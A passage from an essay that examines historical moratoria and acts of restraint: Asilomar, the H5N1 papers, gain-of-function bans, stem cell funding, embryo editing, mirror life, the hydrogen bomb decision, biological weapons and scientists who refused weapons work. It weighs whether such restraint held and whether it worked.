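| Risky virus research | The US government | Federal money for making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new review procedure |
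| Heritable genome editing | The organisers of an international summit | Pregnancies from embryos with edited genes | Since December 2015, with a breach in 2018 | Still in place |
| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists | Creating bacteria built from mirror-image molecules | Since December 2024 | Still in place |

It is fairly easy to find out whether scientists obeyed these moratoria, but much harder to tell whether obeying them prevented any harm, because the accidents and attacks people feared might not have happened even without a moratorium.

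### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that most of the people using it were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, scientists at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to make their worries public. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous until an international meeting could assess the risks.

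Some scientists thought that caution would hold back research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. If scientists believed in that mission, he said, "it behooves us to accept some risk."

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the moratorium as universally observed. That may be too strong, since the paper is about AI and mentions the moratorium only in passing, and nobody was inspecting laboratories in 1974. But Berg's request was certainly easier to accept than Leo Szilard's had been in 1939. It came from leaders of the field who were giving up their own experiments, and it asked for a delay of months.

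The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if scientists designed each experiment with containment that matched its estimated risk. They still wanted to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines, which it began to relax within a few years as fears of an accident faded.

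The moratorium lasted only seven months, but the guidelines are still in force half a century later. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and has less red tape for low-risk research. The public can comment until 19 October 2026.

Critics doubt that the scientists at Asilomar were as selfless as the usual story suggests. Berg himself later wrote that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues more harshly that biologists redefined a public question as a technical one that only they could credibly discuss. Neither criticism, even if true, makes the moratorium a failure. Fear of legislation probably helped it succeed, because anyone who broke it risked bringing stricter rules on the whole field.

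But the organisers' narrow agenda excluded biological weapons, and containment rules do little against them. These rules are designed for researchers who want to keep an organism inside the laboratory, whereas someone making a weapon intends to release it. The guidelines also apply only to institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026), so they never bound a foreign military laboratory. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty between states that took effect a month after the meeting.

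### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, independently made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

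Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group sent its paper to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both groups to publish their general findings but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. The board had never made such a request and had no power to enforce it, but the journals held the papers back while the argument went on.

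The board's members reasoned that a pandemic would be so terrible that even a small chance of helping someone start one outweighed the value of publishing the details. Their opponents replied that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also doubted that the details would stay secret, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and many colleagues and reviewers had seen the papers. The board's plan also depended on giving the missing details privately to people with a good reason to see them, but the government had no system for doing this.

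On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for sixty days so that governments and scientists could discuss them. A meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) the next month favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board reversed its position after reviewing revised versions that gave a clearer account of the risks and benefits. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six.

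The Dutch government had more power than the American board because it could treat sending a paper abroad as an export. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) recounts that the government required Fouchier to apply for an export licence, which it later granted. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June, so the details stayed out of print for about six months after the board's request.

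The researchers had promised to pause for sixty days, but the pause lasted a year. When they ended it in January 2013, they said that laboratories in countries without clear rules, including the United States, should wait until those rules existed. The pause gave governments time to write the rules, but it came too late to affect the discovery that had caused the alarm. By then two groups had the results, and each would have had to trust the other to keep them secret.

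### From a funding pause to a funding ban

The bird flu experiments were a kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The term covers much of ordinary biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) points out that such changes often happen in nature as well as in the laboratory. A government that wants to stop only the dangerous research therefore has to define it, and American officials have been trying to do so since 2012.

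In the summer of 2014, accidents at American government laboratories revived the fear that a dangerous virus might escape. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread, and asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a procedure for reviewing proposals one by one. Between 2012 and 2024 the U.S. government issued four policies on this kind of research.

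President Trump ordered a replacement for the last of these in May 2025, and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) claims, as one of its reasons, that laboratory accidents or similar incidents probably caused Covid-19 and the Russian flu of 1977. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. The White House missed its deadline for the new policy, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

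*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) turns the temporary stop into a ban on federal funding. The ban covers research that aims to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that only might have such a result can still get federal funding, but an independent body must review it first. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either group. The independent body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say fall into neither, and a scientist who fails to report dangerous work can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

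A laboratory that takes no federal money can still legally do the banned experiments. The officials who wrote the policy acknowledge that stopping such laboratories would require new legislation, and for now they only urge them to adopt similar safeguards. Universities that receive federal money must report any dangerous work that other funders pay for. The ban also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on an American list of concern.

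In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Bhattacharya calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The virologist Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of dangerous gain-of-function research, welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and thinks it would rule out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease specialists say the policy could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports a similar warning from the American Society for Microbiology.

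Both sides are relying on predictions, because the detailed rules are not yet due. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days to write them, but the policy itself allows 180. The deadline would be mid-November 2026 under the first figure and January 2027 under the second. The projects NIH flagged in 2025, including any that turn out to be harmless, stay paused until NIH has its own rules.

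### Does a funding limit only move the work?

One objection to a ban on American funding is that the research will continue with private money or abroad. The best evidence comes from research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, so many people objected on moral grounds. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. He did not restrict private or state money.

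*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells with 51 on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields had breakthroughs in 1998 and excited biologists about equally, but the new policy applied only to stem cells. The economists counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each set of papers up to 2007, treating a citation as a sign that someone was building on the earlier work.

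Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how American output changed relative to foreign output in the two fields. Suppose Americans and foreigners published equal numbers of follow-up papers in both fields before 2001. Afterwards the numbers stay equal in RNA interference, but Americans publish only 60 stem-cell papers for every 100 foreign ones. They would then attribute a 40% fall to the policy. Comparing American stem-cell papers before and after 2001 would not be enough, because science was spreading to other countries anyway.

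American follow-up research on stem cells fell by 51% in 2001, relative to research abroad and to the pattern in RNA interference. It was 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant, although a study that starts from only 16 papers could easily miss a moderate gap. The fall began before Bush announced his policy, while his new administration had all applications on hold, so uncertainty about the rules may have harmed research as much as the rules did.

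The recovery depended on access to other funding. The average fall at the 25 leading American research universities was about 33%, and they had almost fully recovered by 2004. Elsewhere in the country the average fall was about 46%, and the recovery was incomplete. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work in laboratories separate from any federally funded research. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but was unaffected after that, while the number by Americans alone fell the most.

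*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, goes further and argues that the limits increased stem-cell funding and research worldwide by prompting states, companies and donors to pay. Furman and colleagues estimate that private money roughly matched federal money in these years. But little of the promised state money had arrived when the recovery began. Furman and colleagues also found no significant change in worldwide stem-cell research relative to research on RNA interference, so their study doesn't support the claim of an overall increase. It also can't show how far foreign laboratories made up for the missing American work.

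The American limit on stem cell funding was mild and banned nothing, but it roughly halved American output for three years compared with what the economists expected, so it did more than move the work elsewhere. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get around such limits most easily when a field is exciting, other money is available, and most scientists disagree with the reason for the limit. All three conditions held for stem cells, but they are less true of risky virus research, because virologists are divided about it and donors have less reason to pay for it. A ban on federal funding might therefore hold back American virologists for longer, but a foreign government could still pay for the same experiments.

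### Heritable genome editing

Around 2012 biologists developed CRISPR, a much easier way to edit genes. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. Embryo editing, though not a weapon, tests whether a worldwide moratorium can survive when one scientist ignores it.

In 2015 a group of scientists called for a halt to heritable gene editing and presented Asilomar as their model. *Trust in Science* points out that some of them had also led the call for a moratorium in the 1970s. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable. They could not enforce this. Many countries already banned the practice, but others had only guidelines or no rules.

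In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. A few colleagues, including some in the United States, had known of his plans, but none stopped him or made the plans public. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

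People who agreed that He Jiankui had acted wrongly disagreed about how to respond to the breach. The organisers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong when the news came out, said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical use. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called instead for a formal moratorium, in which governments would promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Later that year Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature.

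He Jiankui's experiment shows that a moratorium without enforcement cannot stop a determined individual with enough skill and money. But other scientists did not rush to follow him, as they might have if the moratorium had depended only on mutual trust. His prison sentence and disgrace gave them another reason to hold back. The moratorium could survive his breach because the physical risk fell on a few children and their descendants, but one breach can do much more damage if the product spreads by itself.

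### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form, and these might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who know most about the subject think doing so is at least ten years away.

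In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that nobody should make a mirror organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe. They feared that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and they published a 299-page technical report to support the warning. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates. Two of the group write in Think Global Health that some members had spent years working towards this technology. The New York Times (2024) reported that the group wanted a ban on research that could lead to a mirror organism.

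The 38 scientists who warned against creating mirror life in 2024 asked for restraint before anyone had made the discovery, as Szilard did in 1935, but they were leaders of their field and had a detailed case. It is also easier for scientists to give up a distant goal than a result they are about to publish. The group would still allow work on mirror molecules, so a chemist using them to develop a drug can support the proposal and continue that work.

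The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private research funder, has responded by saying that it will not support attempts to create mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, wants laws to prevent anyone from making them. In July 2026, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) stated that governments had not yet set out a policy response. This was already slightly out of date, because a footnote to the U.S. government's new funding policy includes creating mirror organisms among the work the policy bans. The U.S. government's National Science Foundation had made two grants linked to mirror life as recently as 2019.

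Some people doubt that the danger is so clear. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, British scientific advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system but also be less able to infect ordinary cells. Nobody can observe such a bacterium without making one, so the evidence has to come from experiments on separate molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary infections. Some laboratories have said they aim to build a living mirror cell. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, expect that someone may go ahead because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk, or want a weapon.

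This moratorium has to hold without a single failure for as long as the danger remains, which none of the earlier ones did. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaks it, the chance that it holds for fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. For a 95% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%. The moratorium on heritable editing failed within three years, so one that is only as reliable would not be good enough.

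The RAND researchers draw similar conclusions in a 2026 strategy, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises. They think prevention must start before anyone makes a mirror organism, because containing one may be impossible. They reject secrecy, since the materials and skills are already spread around the world and hiding the work would make rivals suspicious. They want the United States to start by sharing its risk assessments with China and other scientific powers, and then develop ways to check that nobody is cheating.

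Governments would also have to decide at what stage to prohibit the research. A ban on the finished bacterium would interfere very little with useful chemistry, but a laboratory could then legally make all the parts. A ban on the most important parts would be safer but would block some research that has other uses. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and limiting work that aims at mirror life, but not work on useful mirror molecules. Glass agrees that the rules must be precise about which research can continue.

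## Have states refrained from building weapons they knew were possible?

In the autumn of 1949 the American government had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to make deuterium nuclei fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, with no limit in principle. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years, but nobody knew how to ignite the fuel.

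President Truman announced on 23 September that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build the Super. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, agreed. At Strauss's request, the commission consulted its scientific advisers.

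### The advisers' report

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. The eight members present thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none would endorse a high-priority programme. They also asked for more explosive material and for atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

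Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the Super. They wrote that using it would mean slaughtering vast numbers of civilians and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They thought that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs. They hoped an American example would help limit war, and they thought mankind would be better off without a demonstration that such a bomb could work.

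Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to a pledge by other nations not to build it either. They thought the United States could probably detect a test from a distance, even without inspectors. Since only a test could show whether a design worked, a country that broke the pledge would probably reveal itself before it had a reliable weapon.

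### The case for going ahead

In November, the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners sent Truman their own memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). All five agreed that the Super had no apparent peaceful use, that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as fast as the United States, and that Americans could detect the first Soviet test. They also agreed that by 1956, building the Super might not let the United States destroy much more area than building more atomic bombs would.

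They still disagreed about what to do. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two others opposed the programme. One of them, Henry Smyth, who had written the Smyth Report, pointed out that a decision not to build the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controlling such weapons, and to build the Super if that failed. Dean argued that publicly renouncing the Super would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

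The Joint Chiefs of Staff took a harder line in *The United States Military Position* (1949). They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and made the inevitability claim that American abstention would not prevent its development elsewhere. In 1949, though, "elsewhere" meant mainly the Soviet Union, so the claim depended on what one government would do.

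Two days later, Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, asked for a programme at the highest priority. He argued that a government of atheists would neither give up a weapon on moral grounds nor believe an American promise to do so. He added that if the United States later changed its mind during a crisis, other countries might take this as a sign of hostile intent. He thought the weapon might take only about two years and that a Soviet programme could already be well along.

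### Seven minutes with Truman

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed Truman's decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson for a recommendation. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought Stalin would follow an American example. Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason.

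By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' position made sense. When the three men brought him their recommendation on 31 January, the meeting lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They all nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Secrecy helped the supporters of the hydrogen bomb. The scientific advisers kept their recommendations secret, as instructed, while McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief in favour of building it. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, so he could not judge whether it needed something bigger. Newspapers printed almost nothing about the issue until mid-January, and Truman then hurried to decide before a public debate could develop.

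In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) promised that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States had proposed such a plan in 1946, based on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations in which an international authority would have controlled every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator.

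The plan failed because neither government would take the first risk. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto or admit inspectors with wide powers. By 1949 this experience had made American officials wary of proposing anything weaker. Oppenheimer told Kennan that a less binding plan would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

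### Would restraint have stopped Stalin?

The Soviet government made the hydrogen bomb a high priority after its atomic test in August 1949, before Truman's announcement, and had already received information about American work from Klaus Fuchs (Nuclear Museum, *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program*, 2014). But the announcement may have sped up the programme. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that the committee in charge discussed the project within four days of the announcement, and that the Council of Ministers formally ordered the design and construction work on 26 February.

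Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who led the Soviet design work and later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have been useless. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his judgement that Soviet leaders would have seen it "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and would have taken advantage of it. Sakharov did not make the Kremlin's decisions, but he had worked inside the Soviet system and had no reason to please American hawks. His view is strong evidence that Stalin would not have followed an American example of restraint.

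Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) how much danger the United States would have been in if it had held back and the Soviet Union had not. He assumed that the Soviet programme would have gone ahead anyway, and that the United States would have started its own after the Soviet test of August 1953. The bomb tested that August used some fusion fuel but was not a true superbomb, and it probably had a smaller yield than the 500-kiloton fission bomb the Americans had tested in 1952.

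| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

The American dates come from adding the time the programme actually took, a little under three years, to August 1953. York thought better computers and continuing research on fusion might have shortened that time by several months. He expected a later Soviet test because the Soviet Union would not have had the American explosion of 1952 to show that a much better design existed, or its fallout to analyse.

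In York's worst case, the Soviet Union might have had the hydrogen bomb first, but by no more than about five months. He thought this would hardly have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large number of weapons takes far longer and the Americans had many more atomic bombs. The weak point in his argument is that the timing of inventions is hard to predict. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial idea while preparing a test that was part of the American response to the first Soviet atomic bomb, and nobody can be sure they would have found it as quickly in a later programme.

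York put the chance that restraint would have prevented the superbomb at much less than even. But he argued that the delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were in power. His argument is compatible with Sakharov's, because it holds even if Stalin would have taken advantage of American restraint.

Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought that any president who held back would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead. He thought Truman was right to choose building the bomb over unilateral restraint, but that he should also have had a third option, an agreement that neither country would test a thermonuclear bomb. Such an agreement would have allowed theoretical work and could have been verified without inspectors, using the same methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test.

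The commission told Truman in its memorandum that Fermi and Rabi wanted a Soviet pledge and that Dean and Strauss wanted secret talks. Bundy's claim that nobody presented such alternatives to Truman is therefore slightly too strong. But nobody worked either suggestion into a proposal, and neither government ever raised the matter with the other.

Sakharov's judgement is a weaker argument against a test ban than against unilateral restraint. Stalin might have refused a ban, or signed one and secretly prepared a test. If he had refused, the United States could have gone ahead after a short delay. If he had cheated, a test would probably have exposed him, leaving the Americans in something like York's worst case. A test ban was therefore worth offering, even though Stalin would probably have rejected it.

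### A treaty that one side broke

Twenty years later the United States did give up a class of weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence. His reasons were partly practical. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Developing cheap weapons that could kill whole populations would also have shown poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

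The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

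Alibek's account fits what Strauss and Sakharov said about the hydrogen bomb. A rival may see sincere restraint as a trick, especially if it has no way to check. But the Soviet violation doesn't prove that Nixon made a mistake, because the United States still had its nuclear deterrent and so gave up little by stopping.

A ban on the hydrogen bomb would have been easier to enforce than one on biological weapons. A hydrogen bomb test is very hard to hide, whereas a laboratory can use much the same equipment to study anthrax for a vaccine or for a weapon. Yet the superpowers signed a treaty on biological weapons, and they never discussed a ban on the hydrogen bomb before they had tested it.

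### How many abandoned weapons show restraint?

Most of the countries that have considered an atomic bomb do not have one. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so about 22 to 29 of those programmes did not lead to a current arsenal.

This is a remarkable record, but the reasons varied. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s amid public opposition and rising costs. South Korea stopped in the 1970s under American pressure. Air strikes, war and inspections ended Iraq's programme, so Iraq did not restrain itself. South Africa went furthest. It dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, as the threats they were built to deter receded. Maas's total also includes states that only considered a programme and so may have given up very little.

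These states were also deciding whether to copy a weapon that others already had. Their restraint reduced the number of nuclear powers but could not keep the bomb from existing. In 1949 the United States had the rarer opportunity to refrain from developing a weapon that nobody had built.

Maas's other cases are just as mixed. He lists ten groups of technologies that governments deliberately dropped or limited. The table below sorts them by the reasons he gives.

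| Reason Maas gives | Cases |
|---|---|
| Treaties or concern about risk | Exotic American nuclear missiles and space-based defences; weather control |
| Risk and cost | Nuclear-powered aircraft |
| Officials' conflicts of interest | French hovertrains |
| Money moved to more practical work | An American military project to build thinking machines |
| None | Teller's ten-gigaton bomb; most nuclear weapons programmes; radioactive "death dust"; limits on biological weapons programmes; a Soviet computer network; half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals |

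Only the top row clearly resembles restraint, though "risk" there may include danger to the country that would have owned the weapon. Concern about harm probably explains some cases in the bottom row, but a short survey cannot show how many. Maas acknowledges that governments often drop a technology because they expect it to fail, cost too much or duplicate something they already have.

He also argues that historians underestimate how often restraint happens, because people remember the weapons states built and forget the proposals they abandoned. Suppose states consider 100 weapons, build 20 and abandon 80. If historians know about all 20 but only 10 of the others, they will think states build two-thirds of the weapons they consider, when the true figure is one-fifth.

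That is a good reason to doubt that states build everything they can, but a weaker reason to think that restraint is common. If concern about harm stopped only four of the 80 abandoned weapons, finding the missing records would add many failed and unaffordable projects but hardly any cases of restraint. Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it is. In the late 1970s, a count of states that had given up biological weapons might well have included the Soviet Union, which was secretly still developing them.

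Maas is more persuasive when he warns that people may mistake restraint for technical failure. The hydrogen bomb design that Teller favoured in 1949 would not have worked. If Truman had accepted his advisers' recommendation not to pursue the Super, historians might now describe it as an impractical idea that the Americans sensibly dropped, rather than as a weapon they chose not to build.

### Three civilian technologies

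Outside the military, it is sometimes easier to find out why people held back. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases where someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not directly affect them. This definition excludes projects that were merely expensive or unlikely to work.

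AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger. The first is on geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Geoengineering might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. But climate scientists and campaigners have effectively blocked the experiments that would show whether it is safe, and opponents then cite the lack of evidence about safety. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

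Nuclear power has faced political opposition as well as scientific doubts. Italy banned it after a referendum, and AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation raised the cost of building American plants tenfold. With fewer plants being built, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so limits on deployment slowed development too. France built many plants in the same period, which shows how much public attitudes can differ between neighbouring countries.

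Human challenge trials test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that these trials could have brought forward Covid-19 vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for a Covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in other ways. Ethics boards get the blame if a trial they approve goes wrong but hardly any credit if it goes well, so they have a strong reason to refuse.

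These cases show that social norms and regulators can hold back very valuable technologies, sometimes mistakenly. They are less relevant to weapons because the developers of these technologies would not have received all the value. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusion. A drug company could not have collected most of the benefit of ending the pandemic a month earlier, and no single country would receive all the benefits of a cooler planet. A government that builds a powerful weapon expects to keep most of the advantage, so it has more reason to ignore a norm against building it. AI Impacts gives Soviet biological weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people condemned.

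### Conditions that favour restraint

Maas suggests three conditions that have helped states hold back on their own: one institution controls the work, development is long and uncertain and yields nothing profitable along the way, and the public dislikes the technology. The history of the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons adds two more. A state gives up less if another weapon would do the same job, and it can more safely agree to stop if it can detect cheating.

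| Condition | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | Biological weapons, 1969–1972 |
|---|---|---|
| One institution controls the work | Yes, within each country | Yes, within each country |
| Nothing useful along the way | Mostly; no peaceful use, but some help for fission bombs | No; the research also helps medicine and defence |
| Public aversion | Little chance to form, because of secrecy | Strong |
| A substitute exists | Yes, though the military disagreed | Yes, for nuclear powers |
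| Others can detect cheating | Yes, at the first test | No |
| Result | Both superpowers built it | The United States stopped; the Soviet Union cheated |

Central control makes restraint easier because one decision can end a programme, but one decision can also easily start one, as Truman showed. Central control within each country also does not remove the rivalry between countries. Useful products along the way make stopping harder, because they pay for further work and give more people a reason to defend that work. In a democracy, public aversion can make a weapon politically damaging, but only if the public knows about the weapon. Soviet leaders had much less to fear from public opinion.

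These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are better used as a checklist than as a formula. The hydrogen bomb met most of them, but the United States still built it, mainly because American leaders distrusted Stalin and never tested whether he would agree to a ban.

Restraint also depends on when it is proposed. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush pressed Acheson to postpone the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, arguing that after the test it would be too late to prevent such weapons. By then the Americans had a promising design and strong political support for testing it. Acheson would not try to stop the test, and nobody took the proposal to Truman.

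## Should a scientist hold back if someone else may go ahead?

Governments decided whether to build the hydrogen bomb, but each scientist had to decide whether to help. Some refused to work on weapons, knowing that others would probably take their place.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He thought such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that giving out information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use the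 weapon. He promised not to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal was only a formal protest. He also attacked military secrecy, which he thought would eventually kill science, and said he would not accept censorship unless he had a part in it. In *Pure Science*, an article in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and conceded that Wiener's less moral critics had the better logic. Wiener later moved towards their view, writing in his book *Cybernetics* (1948) that suppressing the new technology of automatic control would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers.

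The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. He had begun work on the bomb in England because he believed that only the threat of retaliation would stop Germany from using one, as he explained in an essay that *leaving manhatten project* (2005) quotes. In March 1944 he heard General Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home.

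Few of Rotblat's colleagues did the same. He recalled that their most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers, and most had no moral doubts. Security officers had wrongly suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union and made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he could not try to persuade the others. He spent the rest of his scientific career in medical physics.

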